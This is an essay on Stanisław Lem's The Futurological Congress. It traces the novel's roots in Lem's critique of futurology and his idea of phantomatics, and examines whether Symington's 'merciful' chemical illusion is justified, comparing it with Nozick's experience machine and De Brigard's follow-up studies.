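# Stanisław Lem's The Futurological Congress: a drugged paradise over a ruined world

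## Lem, futurology and imagined illusion machines before 1971

*The Futurological Congress* is a short comic novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, who finished it in November 1970 and published it as a book in 1971. Its narrator, the space traveller Ijon Tichy, wakes in a rich and peaceful future. He then learns that drugs produce most of what he sees, and that people are really starving and freezing on an overcrowded Earth. The novel's central question is whether anyone may keep people happy by hiding the truth from them. The novel also grew out of Lem's non-fiction of the 1960s, in which he asked why forecasts fail and whether a machine could produce an illusion that nobody could detect.

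### Lem and Ijon Tichy

Lem (1921–2006) came from a Jewish family in Lwów, Poland (now Lviv, Ukraine). The German occupation interrupted his medical studies. He survived it on false papers, working as a car mechanic and welder, while the Nazis murdered most of his family. After the war he moved to Kraków and resumed studying medicine. He also wrote essays on scientific method there until, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Lem, Stanisław*, he came into conflict with the official cult of Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet biologist whose theory of heredity had become state doctrine. Meanwhile, a Kraków seminar was asking institutions in Canada and the United States for books. These included Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, the founding work on feedback and control in machines and animals. In *Between an Animal and a Machine*, Majewski (2018) quotes Lem's recollection of reading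 it with a dictionary and learning English as he went.

Lem is best known abroad for the novel *Solaris* (1961). The Tichy stories belong to a more grotesque side of his work. They first appeared in book form in 1957, as *The Star Diaries*, and by 1971 there were fourteen "voyages" and eight other tales. Tichy goes from one absurd society to the next and reports what he finds, much as Gulliver does. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* places Lem in the line of Swift and Voltaire.

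### Futurology and what Lem had against it

Futurology tried to make prediction a science. Around 1970 that largely meant experts projecting current trends, in population, energy use or weapons, into the future. The mood was bleak. Hryniewicz (2025), in *Stanisława Lema archeologia przyszłości. Przypadek Kongresu futurologicznego*, sets the novel against the Cuban missile crisis, the Vietnam War and the revolts of 1968, the year the physicist Max Born wrote that nature's attempt to produce a thinking being on Earth seemed to have failed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would soon start work for the Club of Rome on *The Limits to Growth*, a grim report published in 1972. Lem's fictional futurologists meet over the same worries, which The Paris Review summarizes as overpopulation, dwindling resources and famine.

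Lem had explained why he distrusted this kind of forecasting in the first chapter of *Summa Technologiae* (1964, in English 2013), a long treatise on where technology might go. The chapter is largely a catalogue of ways to get the future wrong. People extend a new technology "by means of straight lines", as nineteenth-century illustrators did when they imagined a world full of balloons, or one run entirely on steam. Lem thought his contemporaries were doing the same when they gave spaceships helmsmen and watch officers. Forecasters also miss unexpected inventions, such as cybernetics, which was his example. And they prefer predictions with a definite ending. Someone in the 1930s, told that by 1960 two hostile camps would each be able to annihilate the other, would have predicted total destruction or total disarmament, but more than fifteen years passed with neither.

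Specialists did no better in his account. In 1948 the physicist P. M. S. Blackett expected nuclear weapons to stay in the kiloton range, since no target would be worth a bigger bomb. Around 1955 others expected fusion power before long. The balloon world carries a trend too far and Blackett cut one off too early, but the common fault is that the forecaster lets one thing change and holds everything else still. Hryniewicz argues that projecting a civilization's dominant trend into the future assumes that other things stay equal, which nobody can justify assuming about a whole planet over decades. The objection has less force against a conditional forecast, made to warn of what will happen unless somebody changes course.

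The science-fiction writer Marek Oramus, on Culture.pl, recalls a ruder version in which Lem compared futurology to firing a machine gun in a china shop, where you never know what you will hit. In a Polish interview for the same site, Oramus says that Lem wrote the *Summa* with practically no access to Western material. That can only be true of Western futurology and science fiction, because the book discusses Blackett, American brain research and the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer, and Lem had been reading Wiener since his Kraków days.

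Lem still speculated, proposing to discuss any possibilities he could deduce from present knowledge, "no matter how improbable their actualization". Majewski calls the *Summa* an untypical work of futurology, but also quotes a 1972 letter in which Lem denies ever having done futurology "as it is conceived today". The two statements are compatible, because in the *Summa* Lem mostly considers what the laws of nature would let somebody build and what would follow if somebody did, and says much less about when it might happen.

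In *Science Fiction and Futurology*, his enormous 1970 study, Lem made a different complaint, about technology itself. In a passage that Hryniewicz quotes, Lem argues that a civilization that tries to improve its culture with engineering methods destroys the values it has inherited. Nobody can argue rationally against any single improvement, because science and logic cannot prove those values. Hryniewicz takes this worry, which better forecasting would not remove, as a key to the novel.

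### Phantomatics

Lem thought somebody might build a machine for perfect illusions, and he called the art of making them phantomatics. He introduced it with an experiment that falls short of a perfect illusion. A man sits on a veranda with a rose in his hand while technicians record every impulse that travels along his sensory nerves. They then lay him in a tepid bath in a dark room and play the recording back into the same nerves. He sees the garden, the sky and the rose again. But if he decides to get up and reaches for the railing, he grabs air, because the recording still has him sitting in his chair. Lem says this is no different in kind from theatre or film, because the information runs only one way.

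Phantomatics relies on feedback. The machine feeds the man's senses, picks up the impulses his brain sends to his muscles in reply, and at once alters the next sensations to fit. If he turns his head in a pharaoh's throne room, he sees the back of the room. No one could script all his possible moves in advance, so the machine works from a general theme, such as Egypt under the eleventh dynasty, and draws on a large store of facts as he wanders about. Wojewoda (2018), in *Człowiek w fantomatycznym świecie (Według Summy Technologiae Stanisława Lema)*, likewise treats this feedback as what separates phantomatics from art.

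A customer remembers buying a ticket, so he knows when the session begins, but he cannot be sure that it has ended. In Lem's example, he orders a trip to the Rockies, enjoys it and wakes up. An assistant removes the electrodes and sees him to the door. In the street, houses are collapsing and a saucer full of Martians is coming down, so the waking, the assistant and the door were all part of the illusion. Then the saucer vanishes and he is back in the armchair, where a polite technician explains that this was a higher-level programme. He goes home to bed, and next morning he finds that an old wartime shell has blown up his office. He cannot tell whether this is real, because shells left over from wars do sometimes explode.

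Lem then works through the tests that such a man might try. He could do a hundred squats. An illusion of exercise puts no lactic acid in the muscles, so if he ends up sweating and breathless, he is probably in the real world. But a better machine could let him really move and add carbon dioxide to his air. He could check something that only he knows, such as a desk drawer that sticks. If the drawer slides open, that seems to expose the illusion, but his wife may tell him that she had a carpenter in that morning. He could ask a clever friend for help, but if the friend is part of the illusion, he has revealed his suspicion to the machine. Lem concludes that a person can think it highly probable that he is in the real world but can never be certain. He also concludes that the phantomatic world is completely solitary, with room for only one real person at a time.

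Lem thought the invention would be useful for training surgeons and pilots, occupying crews on long space flights and giving sight to many blind people. As entertainment, he thought it would leave a "craving for authenticity" unsatisfied, at least in anyone who knew the experience was an illusion. People want the real van Gogh even when only a team of experts can tell it from the copy. He ruled out a whole civilization living this way, because even if automatic devices fed everyone, the generation in the machines would be the last. He called this a pleasant suicide and judged it impossible for that reason, but the fact that a choice would be fatal doesn't show that nobody will make it.

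### Drugs are a different matter

Lem saw drugs as related to his machine but distinct from it. Mescaline, hashish and alcohol act on the brain's chemistry, and he treated them as forerunners of what he called central phantomatics, which acts directly on the brain rather than through the senses. His extreme case was an experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, who put electrodes into the brains of rats and gave them a pedal that switched on the current. The current rewarded the rats without showing them a false world, and some of them pressed the pedal for twenty-four hours, up to eight thousand times an hour.

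The ordinary, peripheral machine has the opposite limitation. It controls the scenery completely but cannot directly control how the person responds to it. Two people can sit through the same artificial storm and feel different things. A bank clerk who asks to be Napoleon will see Napoleon's face in the mirror and marshals around him, but he will speak no more French than before. Lem had a separate word, cerebromatics, for changing the brain itself, and he named existing drugs as a crude beginning. The two methods overlap slightly. By Lem's own account, a long enough run of staged cruelty could persuade a trusting man that people are not good, though it would do so slowly, through evidence.

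So the man in the armchair can still think clearly. He can become suspicious, do his squats and look at the drawer. A drug that affected mood and belief as well as sight could remove the wish to check, or make the result seem unimportant. The drugs that deceive people in Lem's novel work in this way. Wojewoda is right that Lem reused the stacked illusions of the *Summa* in the novel, but Lem produced them by different means and did not use the word phantomatics in the Tichy stories. Lem's argument about a last generation also does not apply to the novel, since drugged people can stay on their feet and go on eating and having children.

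### Livingston's objection

In 1991 Lem returned to the subject in an essay called "Thirty Years Later", claiming that the new virtual-reality equipment had proved him right. Paisley Livingston, writing in *electronic book review*, replied that Lem was conflating several claims. The first is that the idea of an undetectable illusion contains no contradiction. The second, much stronger, is that such an illusion is physically possible and that engineers will one day produce it. The third, more modest, is that they will produce something close to it for some experiences, mainly of sight and hearing. The headsets of the time supported only the third claim, and only on a generous reading. A person who can still feel the real floor is not lost in the illusion the way the man in the armchair is. Livingston added that no machine could yet simulate an ordinary conversation. Machines can now largely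 do this, though nobody has built a device that takes over all the senses at once.

Livingston's deeper objection is to the line Lem draws between perceiving and thinking. The machine is supposed to supply perceptions and leave thoughts alone. Livingston asks us to imagine four people walking into a room with a compact disc player on a table. One sees only a black box, another takes it for an amplifier, and a third recognizes a CD player. The fourth sees John's old CD player, with the long scratch that little Tommy made on it. All four receive the same light, but what each sees *as being there* depends on concepts and memories that the machine does not control. A generic player would fool the first three, but to fool the fourth, the machine must reproduce the scratch. If a visitor wrongly believes that John's player has a scratch, the machine must show him one that never existed, so the programmers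 need an accurate record of the visitor's beliefs rather than of the house. Getting that record would take mind-reading, which Livingston thinks science gives strong grounds for calling impossible.

Lem was more aware of this problem than Livingston suggests. The sticking drawer is a small example of it, and Lem says explicitly that the machine cannot read thoughts. His answer was to have the machine explain the discrepancy away, as it does with the carpenter. That works once or twice, but in a man's own house hundreds of small things would be slightly off and need excuses, and Lem grants that anything unusual will arouse suspicion in someone already on his guard. The objection is much weaker on the Moon or among the fish of a coral reef, where the customer has few expectations to violate. It therefore counts much more against a perfect counterfeit of someone's ordinary life than against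 phantomatics in general. It also counts less against a drug, at least an imaginary one. Lem remarks that in a dream a single brain supplies both the places and the people, and that brain already holds the dreamer's expectations, including those about scratches.

The *Summa* was first published in Polish in 1964, according to the copyright page of the English translation, Majewski's list of editions and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Livingston wrongly dates it to 1962, an error that may come from counting back from the title of Lem's 1991 essay. Lem did write the book in the early 1960s. Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014) reports that, by his own admission, it "sank without a trace" on publication. He kept revising it, and the English text includes later material, such as a section that opens with the words "In 1966".

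### From magazine to translation

The novel reached readers faster than the treatise had. Hryniewicz says Lem finished it in November 1970 and the satirical magazine *Szpilki* first printed it that year, so the magazine must have begun printing it within weeks, if not before Lem had finished. In 1971 it appeared in the volume *Bezsenność* ("Insomnia"). Lem usually set his stories in a vague or very distant future, but here he gave dates, 2039 and then 2098. Hryniewicz points out that Lem's son, born in 1968, would turn 71 in 2039, and reasonably speculates that the child's birth may have prompted Lem to ask what sort of world his son would live in.

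Michael Kandel's English translation came out in 1974, the same year the American philosopher Robert Nozick published his "experience machine" thought experiment. In a letter to Kandel that May, which Hryniewicz quotes, Lem explained that the style changes in the closing part of the novel because he is now really speaking through the narrator. He wanted those pages to read like the work of a good nineteenth-century naturalist.

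## The novel's plot and how its chemical illusion works

Ijon Tichy goes to the Eighth World Futurological Congress because his friend Professor Tarantoga tells him he is expected. When Tichy objects that he knows nothing about futurology, Tarantoga answers that nobody understands pumps either, yet everyone runs to man them at a cry of "Fire!" The congress is about overpopulation, and its organisers have chosen to hold it in the country with the fastest-growing population. In the Polish original this is an invented republic called Kostarykana, which Kandel's English translation changes to Costa Rica.

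### The Hilton and the tap water

The delegates stay in a new Hilton of 106 floors on a four-storey base. In the opening chapter of the Spanish *Congreso de futurología* (1989), Tichy finds an iron bar and a climbing rope in his bathroom, a camouflage cape in the wardrobe and a bag of biscuits under the bed. A card on the door guarantees that the room contains no bomb. Another delegate explains that hotels now supply such things to improve their guests' chances of survival. Extremists have kidnapped two American diplomats and sent a tooth from each. At the welcoming reception, bodyguards shoot an Indian delegate as he reaches into his pocket for a handkerchief, and Tichy has to change his bloodstained shirt.

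That afternoon Tichy drinks a glass of tap water. The lights fail and students start shooting, yet he grows happier by the minute. He falls over a suitcase and laughs at the lump on his forehead. He longs to stroke somebody's head. Then it occurs to him that suffocating in the smoke of his home-made butter candle would be a delightful way to die, and he is alarmed because the thought is so unlike him. He tests himself by picturing his worst enemies and finds that he wants only to embrace them. He is holding a second glass of water when he works out that the first one did this to him, and he pours the water away.

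Tichy remembers reading in *Science News* about benignimizers, drugs that make people kind and cheerful for no reason. Chemists have also made drugs with the opposite effect, which make people beat whoever is nearest. He can still think critically, though every critical thought now reaches him, as he puts it, coated in honey. He realizes he has been drugged because he remembers what he is normally like.

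The congress has too many speakers, 198 from 64 countries, with four minutes each. Everyone has received the papers beforehand, so the speakers just call out the numbers of their main paragraphs. In a passage reprinted on the official Lem site, Lem.pl (2016), an American named Hazelton arrives at 22 by several routes and dismisses an objection by insisting that it is 22 either way. Tichy looks up 22 in the key and finds that it means the end of the world. The scene reminds Hryniewicz of people discussing Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, a work of philosophy in numbered propositions. The agenda lists urban, ecological, atmospheric, energy and food catastrophes, and leaves the technological, military and political ones for the next day.

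One speaker warns that, at present growth rates, humanity will in four hundred years be a ball of bodies expanding at about the speed of light. Lem had mocked this kind of straight-line forecasting in the *Summa*. The Japanese delegation presents a house of 800 levels that would recycle its residents' excrement into artificial shrimp, gingerbread and wine. Samples are available in the hall, and the delegates quietly slide the cocktail sausages under their chairs. The magazine Utne reprinted this scene as Lem's *Dispatches from a Housing Conference in 2039* (2007), but it takes place at the opening congress, not in 2039. The delegates know what is in the sausages, whereas nobody in the future that Tichy is about to visit knows what they are eating.

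### The sewer and the false rescues

The government puts drugs in the water to calm a revolt, but the fighting spreads. Planes then drop "Love Thy Neighbor" bombs, which hit the Hilton by mistake, according to eldavojohn's review of *The Futurological Congress*. Tichy and a fellow futurologist, Professor Trottelreiner, take oxygen masks down into the sewer under the hotel, where the staff have already settled with their own masks. The two men don't have enough oxygen for the night, so they take turns, and whoever is off oxygen breathes the gas and hallucinates. Everything that follows in the book results from breathing the gas.

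Soldiers rescue Tichy and he flies off by jetpack, but he drops into the sewage and finds that he never left the sewer. Rescuers come again, this time with a helicopter, which crashes. He wakes in hospital to learn that surgeons have put his brain into the body of a young black woman. Protesters attack the hospital, and he wakes again as a fat man with red hair. The sewer water ends this hallucination too. When soldiers return, Tichy takes them for another hallucination and refuses to move, and gunmen find him there and shoot him. In the next hospital he thinks nobody is real and calls the staff names such as "Hallucinathan" and "Hallucinda". The doctors give up and freeze him until medicine can help.

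He was right to disbelieve them, since he was lying in the sewer the whole time, but knowing that he was hallucinating did not stop the gas from working.

### Drugs for moods and beliefs

Tichy thaws out in 2039, and from here the book is written as his diary. His doctors introduce him to the new world gradually. It has no wars, and doctors can revive murder victims. A bank will lend anyone any sum without interest and never chase the debt, because most people take a drug that makes them too conscientious to default. The shops sell original Rembrandts cheaply. Yee's (1996) review of *The Futurological Congress* quotes a diary entry in which a "mimicretin" is a computer that plays stupid so that people will leave it in peace.

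Psychem, the chemistry that runs this society, at first affects moods. Tichy starts a relationship with his nurse, Aileen. When they quarrel, she takes recriminol, a drug that makes her more combative, and this prolongs the quarrel. When she asks him to choose which of two pills she should take, he leaves her, disgusted that she cannot make up her mind about him without chemicals. Her feelings are real while they last, and both she and Tichy know that drugs produce them.

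Other drugs produce beliefs. At a party someone slips a little "gospel-credendium" into Tichy's tea. He feels a sudden devotion to his napkin, preaches a sermon founding a new theology around it, and ends on his knees before the teacup. In the entry that Culture.pl quotes, he explains that a few grains will make a person worship whatever is at hand, even a table leg. He still sees the napkin as a napkin throughout the sermon, despite his absurd conviction, and once the dose wears off he can tell that someone tricked him.

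Tichy also meets George Symington, who takes a craftsman's pride in the fantasies of cruelty that his firm, Procrustics Inc., sells. Symington explains that anybody can imagine hitting Joan of Arc with a crowbar, but the customer would then feel like a villain, so the product must persuade him that the crime is his sacred duty. Another company sells pills with several layers. While a man is enjoying himself as Napoleon at Marengo, a marshal can offer him a second pill on a silver tray, which starts another hallucination inside the first. These nested hallucinations resemble the stacked illusions of phantomatics in Lem's *Summa*.

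According to eldavojohn, the worst offence in this society is giving someone psychem without their consent. The authorities turn out to have been doing this to everyone.

### Mascons

Tichy resolves to give up all drugs and tells Trottelreiner, whom he has met again in the future. Trottelreiner replies that the drugs he is refusing are minor compared with mascons, which Tichy has been taking all along because the authorities put them in the air and water.

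A mascon covers a real object with a false image so well that the drugged person "cannot tell which of his perceptions have been altered" (Kandel's translation, quoted in marco's notes on *The Futurological Congress*). Recriminol and gospel-credendium leave traces that a sober person can notice, but a mascon falsifies perception without affecting judgement, so the person reasons perfectly well about a pheasant that isn't there.

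Mascons are also cheap. Trottelreiner explains that a government facing unrest no longer needs the national guard, because it can spray the district and make the inhabitants see paratroops landing and tanks charging. A real tank costs about a million dollars, while an imaginary one costs less than a hundredth of a cent per spectator. But he admits that no fiction can replace food, air and somewhere to live, and that side effects are increasing. More and more people distrust their surroundings. The chemists have developed "dehallucinides" for them, which "create the illusion that there is no illusion". These drugs take away the suspicion that the man in the armchair in the *Summa* could keep.

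The mascons could not work as real drugs. The literary scholar Jerzy Jarzębski, in *Futurologia i chichot diabła*, his afterword to the novel, firmly rejects the idea that chemicals could give a whole society the same precise hallucinations, or even hallucinations that would still seem real after people compared what they saw. Two diners at one table would have to see the same pheasant. A phantomatic machine could in principle do this because it monitors its user and adjusts the scene, but a molecule in the air cannot. Jarzębski calls the mascons a literary device, not a prophecy, and that seems right.

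### What the antidote uncovers

Trottelreiner brings a flask of up'n'at'm to the restaurant. Tichy takes one sniff, and the gilded dining room turns into a concrete bunker, while his stuffed pheasant becomes a grey-brown gruel that sticks to a tin fork. Trottelreiner tells him that the last pheasant died a quarter of a century ago, that more than twenty billion people now live on Earth, and that the authorities hide the planet's condition for humanitarian reasons.

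Stronger doses make the cars and lifts disappear. Tichy has been puzzled since his arrival that everyone in this comfortable city is out of breath. He now sees that people who think they are driving are running through the streets, and that people who think they are in a lift are climbing an empty shaft. Jarzębski describes how the harder a man presses his imaginary accelerator, the faster his wretched body has to run through the dirty snow. Interviewed for *Academia*'s *Lem's Vision* (2017), he adds that they push rickety trolleys with their few belongings. The mascon changes what the driver perceives, but he still has to do the physical work of getting there. Robots move among the crowd, whipping people into order and making sure that everyone gets a share of the aerosol.

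Trottelreiner belongs to the "soothseers", a privileged class allowed to take antidotes because somebody has to know how things really are. Between doses, he hears from a friend that a government bureau has been supplying the soothseers with fakes, which cancel the older mascons but contain new ones. Tichy protests that he has felt the drug work, but this shows only that it removed something. Trottelreiner compares the fakes to the old trick of leaving a few valuables where a burglar will easily find them, in the hope that he will leave without looking for the real treasure.

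When Tichy takes the most powerful antidote, he sees a frozen waste in place of the city. People lie asleep under the snow, apparently at peace, and he understands why he has felt cold ever since he woke up. He suspects that someone has planned these deaths to reduce the population. Where he used to see robots, he now sees people who have been drugged into thinking they are machines. Hryniewicz points out that this reverses the start of the diary, where machines shirk like people. Tichy observes that the falsification began so long ago that even the strongest antidote can only "tear away successive veils, reaching the veils beneath but not the truth".

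### Symington's figures

Tichy climbs a skyscraper in search of whoever is in charge and finds Symington in a modest office. Symington, for whom Procrustics was a sideline, is one of the few who stay awake to manage the illusion. He tells Tichy that the year is 2098 and that Earth has about 95 billion people, 69 billion of them registered and about 26 billion in hiding. (eldavojohn's population figure of 26 billion counts only the people in hiding.) The average annual temperature has fallen by four degrees, and glaciers will reach the city in fifteen or twenty years. Symington says nobody can stop them, so the authorities can only keep them secret, and Tichy replies that he always thought there would be ice in hell.

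The date on Tichy's diary was wrong by 59 years. Trottelreiner's population figure was off too. Although he was licensed to know the truth, he put the population at "more than twenty billion" when it was 95 billion. Lem may simply have been careless, but the discrepancy fits the friend's warning about counterfeit antidotes.

Jarzębski (2014), in *Kongres futurologiczny*, assumes that society must at first have known about the deception and only later turned its back on the truth. The only passage he cites for this is Tichy's remark that he would rather freeze on a rubbish heap and know it. That is evidence of Tichy's attitude, but not of how the system began or whether people ever agreed to it. In the *Academia* interview, Jarzębski describes the deception differently, as a kind of clemency that the authorities grant.

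Symington defends the chemical illusion as a mercy. Tichy rejects this and seizes him by the throat, and they both fall out of the open window.

### Back in the sewer

Tichy lands in the sewage under the Hilton, with Trottelreiner and the others. It is the second day of the congress, and he laughs with relief because his thawing, Aileen and the glaciers were all part of the dream.

The antidote was also part of the dream. The gruel and the pheasant were both hallucinations, and each dose replaced one dream picture with a nastier one. Tichy believed the nastier ones because they explained things such as the panting and the cold, and because they hurt. Neither reason is strong evidence that they were real, since a dream can supply both a puzzle and its solution. The friend's letter about fake restoratives was more accurate than anyone in the dream supposed.

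Jarzębski notes that the only catastrophe that "really" happens in the book is the outbreak of anarchic revolt. This revolt comes at the start, and the state fights it with psychem. Within the story, then, a government did drug its citizens through the water supply. The rest looks like Tichy's poisoned brain reworking the previous day's events. Famine and overpopulation were on the congress's agenda, the Japanese delegates had served food made from waste, and Tichy had already felt the effects of a glass of drugged water. His nightmare extends all this a century into the future, much as a bad futurologist would, so it would be a mistake to read the population of 69 billion as Lem's forecast.

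Jarzębski thinks the sewer is real. Each adventure begins when a helping hand leads Tichy out of the underground and into trouble, and each ends in the same stinking canal, which is familiar and "ours" because it is true. He compares the helping hand to futurology, which also promises a way out. marco is less sure and asks how anyone could know that the last layer is the last. The plot gives this doubt some support. Tichy was in the sewer when the gunmen shot him, but he has no wound at the end, so at least part of that sewer scene was false, and waking up among the rats doesn't by itself prove that he is back in reality. In favour of Jarzębski's reading, the book ends in the sewer, and the final scene takes up the congress where the first day left it. Most readers will accept the sewer as real on those grounds, but Tichy can't use the book's ending as evidence because he doesn't know that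 the story stops there.

### Whether comedy can carry it

In 1974 two young Polish poets, Julian Kornhauser and Adam Zagajewski, attacked the novel in *Świat nie przedstawiony* ("The Unrepresented World"), a book that shaped the literary generation known as the New Wave. They thought Lem had a dramatic subject, a society deceived with chemicals instead of words, and had buried it in puns. "Comedy cannot encode drama, drama must be told dramatically," they wrote, in Culture.pl's translation. They saw the plot as a pretext for making up words.

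The charge has some merit. Trottelreiner asks Tichy for a word, derives "trashmass", "trashmos" and "macrotrashm" from it, and then builds a theory of the stars to fit. The Culture.pl article suggests that Lem may be making fun of his own working method. An early review on Lem.pl described high-spirited finger exercises and a thin plot, and Yee, who likes the book very much, calls it possibly the most frivolous of Lem's humorous works. The critic Małgorzata Szpakowska did not object to the mixture of humor and grimness, and called the novel "one of Lem's funniest but also most grim short stories". Culture.pl agrees with her, and adds that Witold Gombrowicz had already combined the grotesque with drama in Polish literature.

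Many writers before Lem had imagined paradises and nightmares. Jarzębski argues that Lem's invention was to put a utopia and a dystopia in the same place at the same time, with the same people living in both. The comedy comes from the gap between the two, because people feel blissful while their bodies suffer hardships they know nothing about. The man pumping his imaginary accelerator is funny and pitiable for the same reason. Jarzębski also connects the puns to this world, where nothing resists anyone's wishes. People can shape language as they like, so new words multiply as freely as Rembrandts do.

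Lem partly agreed with the poets in a letter to his translator, Kandel, dated 15 May 1974. He wrote that the novel's style becomes plainer when the last veils fall and the "naked hideousness" appears, and he called the street where people lie in the snow the last station of Golgotha. He thus told the worst of the story dramatically, then returned to comedy by dropping his hero back into the sewage.

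## Whether a merciful illusion is justified: the novel and Nozick's experience machine

Symington's defence of the drugs takes up only a few lines, just before Tichy goes for his throat. "We keep this civilisation narcotised, for otherwise it could not endure itself," he says in Kandel's translation, quoted by Culture.pl, and he concludes that nobody may disturb its sleep. In the longer Polish passage that Hryniewicz quotes, Symington goes on to say that if civilisation has to die, it should at least not suffer. He argues that if nobody can change the truth, somebody must cover it up, and that doing so is the last humane duty left.

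Set out in steps, the argument runs:

- Nobody can avert the catastrophe.
- People who knew about it would suffer more, and their knowing would do no good.
- Whoever can spare people pointless suffering ought to do so.
- Therefore those who know must hide the truth from everyone else.

### Who says nothing can be done?

Tichy has only Symington's word that the catastrophe is unavoidable. The four-degree fall in temperature may be a measurement, but the claim that nobody can stop the glaciers is a forecast, and Lem had spent a chapter of the *Summa* on how forecasters go wrong. Symington makes the usual mistake of assuming that everything else will stay the same, including what 69 billion people might do if they knew. Other people normally catch such mistakes by checking the temperature or proposing a scheme that the experts had dismissed. In Symington's world, only the few who run the illusion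 can check, and they have already acted on the forecast. The drugs also help to make the forecast come true, since people who cannot see the ice will not prepare for it.

"Avert" is also too broad. Even if the glaciers are coming, the city has fifteen or twenty years in which people could move, ration food or dig shelters. The sleepers Tichy sees in the snow would presumably go indoors if they knew where they were lying. The novel never confirms his suspicion that somebody planned these deaths, but if he is right, the people who declare the situation hopeless are also deciding who dies.

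Symington's argument about suffering is stronger. If billions of cold, hungry people understood their position, they would be terrified as well. The drugs spare them that terror, though their bodies still go hungry and run through the snow. But knowledge can help even people who are going to die anyway, because they may want to choose whom to be with or what to leave undone. The Polish word that Kandel translates as "narcotised" is *narkoza*, the ordinary term for a general anaesthetic. Surgical anaesthesia differs from the novel's drugging because a surgeon normally asks the patient first and intends the patient to wake up.

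The duty to spare people pointless suffering would support offering the drug to anyone who wanted it. To justify drugging everybody in secret, Symington also needs the claim that nobody has a serious interest in knowing the truth, and Tichy is a counterexample to that claim.

### Tichy's two replies

Tichy gives his first reply before he meets Symington. Standing at a window under the strongest antidote, he wonders whether it will wear off and return him to "Arcadia". To his surprise, the prospect arouses only disgust and fear, "as if" he would sooner freeze in a heap of rubbish, and know it, than owe his relief to phantoms. This feeling shows that he wants something besides comfort, but not that everyone does or that he would feel the same after a month in the snow. Hryniewicz compares him with the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who says that a man will deliberately want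 something ruinous just to prove that people are not piano keys. The likeness is partial, since Tichy wants to know where he is and isn't being perverse.

Tichy makes his second reply to Symington's face. He asks why Symington bothers to convert a man who is about to forget the conversation, and why he uses rational argument if the drugs are so good. Tichy concludes that Symington must know that a victory won by psychem is a fraud.

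This does not quite follow logically. A man might argue with someone he is about to drug because he is lonely or vain, and Symington is certainly vain about his work. But Tichy is right to notice that Symington wants to convince him, when a pinch of gospel-credendium would make him agree with anything. Symington cares about the difference between being believed and merely producing belief, yet he expects everyone else to live without such distinctions. He also says that those who stay awake have the harder lot. Perhaps they do, but they have kept their own contact with reality while denying it to everyone else.

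Symington then loses his temper, announces that he has chemical hells as well as paradises, and reaches for a button on his desk. The threat damages his case more than anything Tichy has said, because it shows that the sleepers' happiness depends on his goodwill. Hryniewicz compares the quarrel to *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Ivan asks his brother whether he would make mankind happy if it meant torturing one small child. The parallel fits the threat to Tichy well but the rest of the scheme less well, because most of the people Symington wrongs are the people he claims to be helping.

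### Nozick's experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked readers whether they would plug into a machine if neuropsychologists could use it to stimulate their brains and give them any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached, unaware that they were there, and think they were writing a great novel or making a friend. They could choose two years' worth of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years.

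Nozick expected readers to refuse, and he suggested three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, and often want the experience only because they want to do the thing. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has long been in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. Third, the machine confines them to a reality that other people have made, with no contact with anything deeper. He then imagined a transformation machine that would make people brave and kind, and a result machine that would produce in the world whatever they would have produced. He thought these would still not satisfy people, because they want to live their lives themselves, "in contact with reality".

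Nozick was arguing against the view that nothing matters to people except how their lives feel from the inside. The best-known version is hedonism about well-being, on which only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. The passage has only four paragraphs, and *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares it to a Rorschach test because readers find such different arguments in it. Nozick ends by warning that if experience isn't all that matters for people, it may not be all that matters for animals either.

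He does not mention Lem. Both men do call a life in the machine a kind of suicide, but Lem meant that a population living that way would have no descendants, and Nozick that the person in the tank would stop being anyone in particular. On other points the machine and the novel are further apart:

| | Nozick's machine | The novel |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The user decides to plug in | The authorities dose everyone through air and water |
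| Knowledge | The user knows beforehand and forgets once inside | Almost nobody knows |
| Control | The user picks the experiences | A few people who stay awake manage the illusion |
| Company | Each user is alone in an illusion | Everyone inhabits the same false city |
| The real world | Readers are to ignore who services the machines | The planet freezes, and people's bodies suffer in it |

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick considered a machine that gives everyone a matching part of the same illusion. He found this less objectionable than solitary delusion, but still objectionable, because people want their world to be real as well as shared. Another of his examples, which involves no machine, is closer to the situation of Symington's victims because the deceived person hasn't agreed to the deception. Parents, he argued, would not wish their child a happy life in which, without his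 ever finding out, critics snicker at his work, his partner is unfaithful and his own children detest him.

Yet Nozick set aside the kind of situation Symington claims to face. He asked whether life on the machine would be the best life, and said explicitly that he was not comparing it with "extremely dire alternatives", such as a life of torture. So a reader can accept everything he says about reality and still think the drugs preferable to freezing while knowing the truth. And a hedonist can condemn Symington for letting people die in the snow when they might have had many more years of pleasure. The experience machine tests what is good for a person, but Symington also needs a right to decide that for other people, which the thought experiment cannot establish.

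Nozick's remark on real drugs fits the novel better. He wrote that some people see psychoactive drugs as small experience machines, while others see them as a way to a deeper reality. Lem's characters have both kinds of drug, or think they do, in mascons and up'n'at'm.

### People who are already inside

In 1994, Adam Kolber reversed the question by asking whether people would leave a machine to which they were already connected, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Experience Machine*. Felipe De Brigard, then a philosophy graduate student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, tested this on undergraduates and published the results in 2010. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, apologizes, and tells you that because of a mix-up your whole life so far has been a computer program. He then asks whether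 you would like to be unplugged.

When the story gave no details of the real life outside, 54% of the students chose to go back to it. Only 13% did when they learned that they were really in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and 50% did when they learned that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. In another version, De Brigard stressed that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% preferred to stay in the machine. The groups were tiny, with 24 students each according to Weijers (2019) in *There's No Place Like Home*, so three people chose the prison and the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the 13%, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was.

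De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. He reasoned that if people cared mainly about reality, they would leave the machine about as readily as they refuse to enter it.

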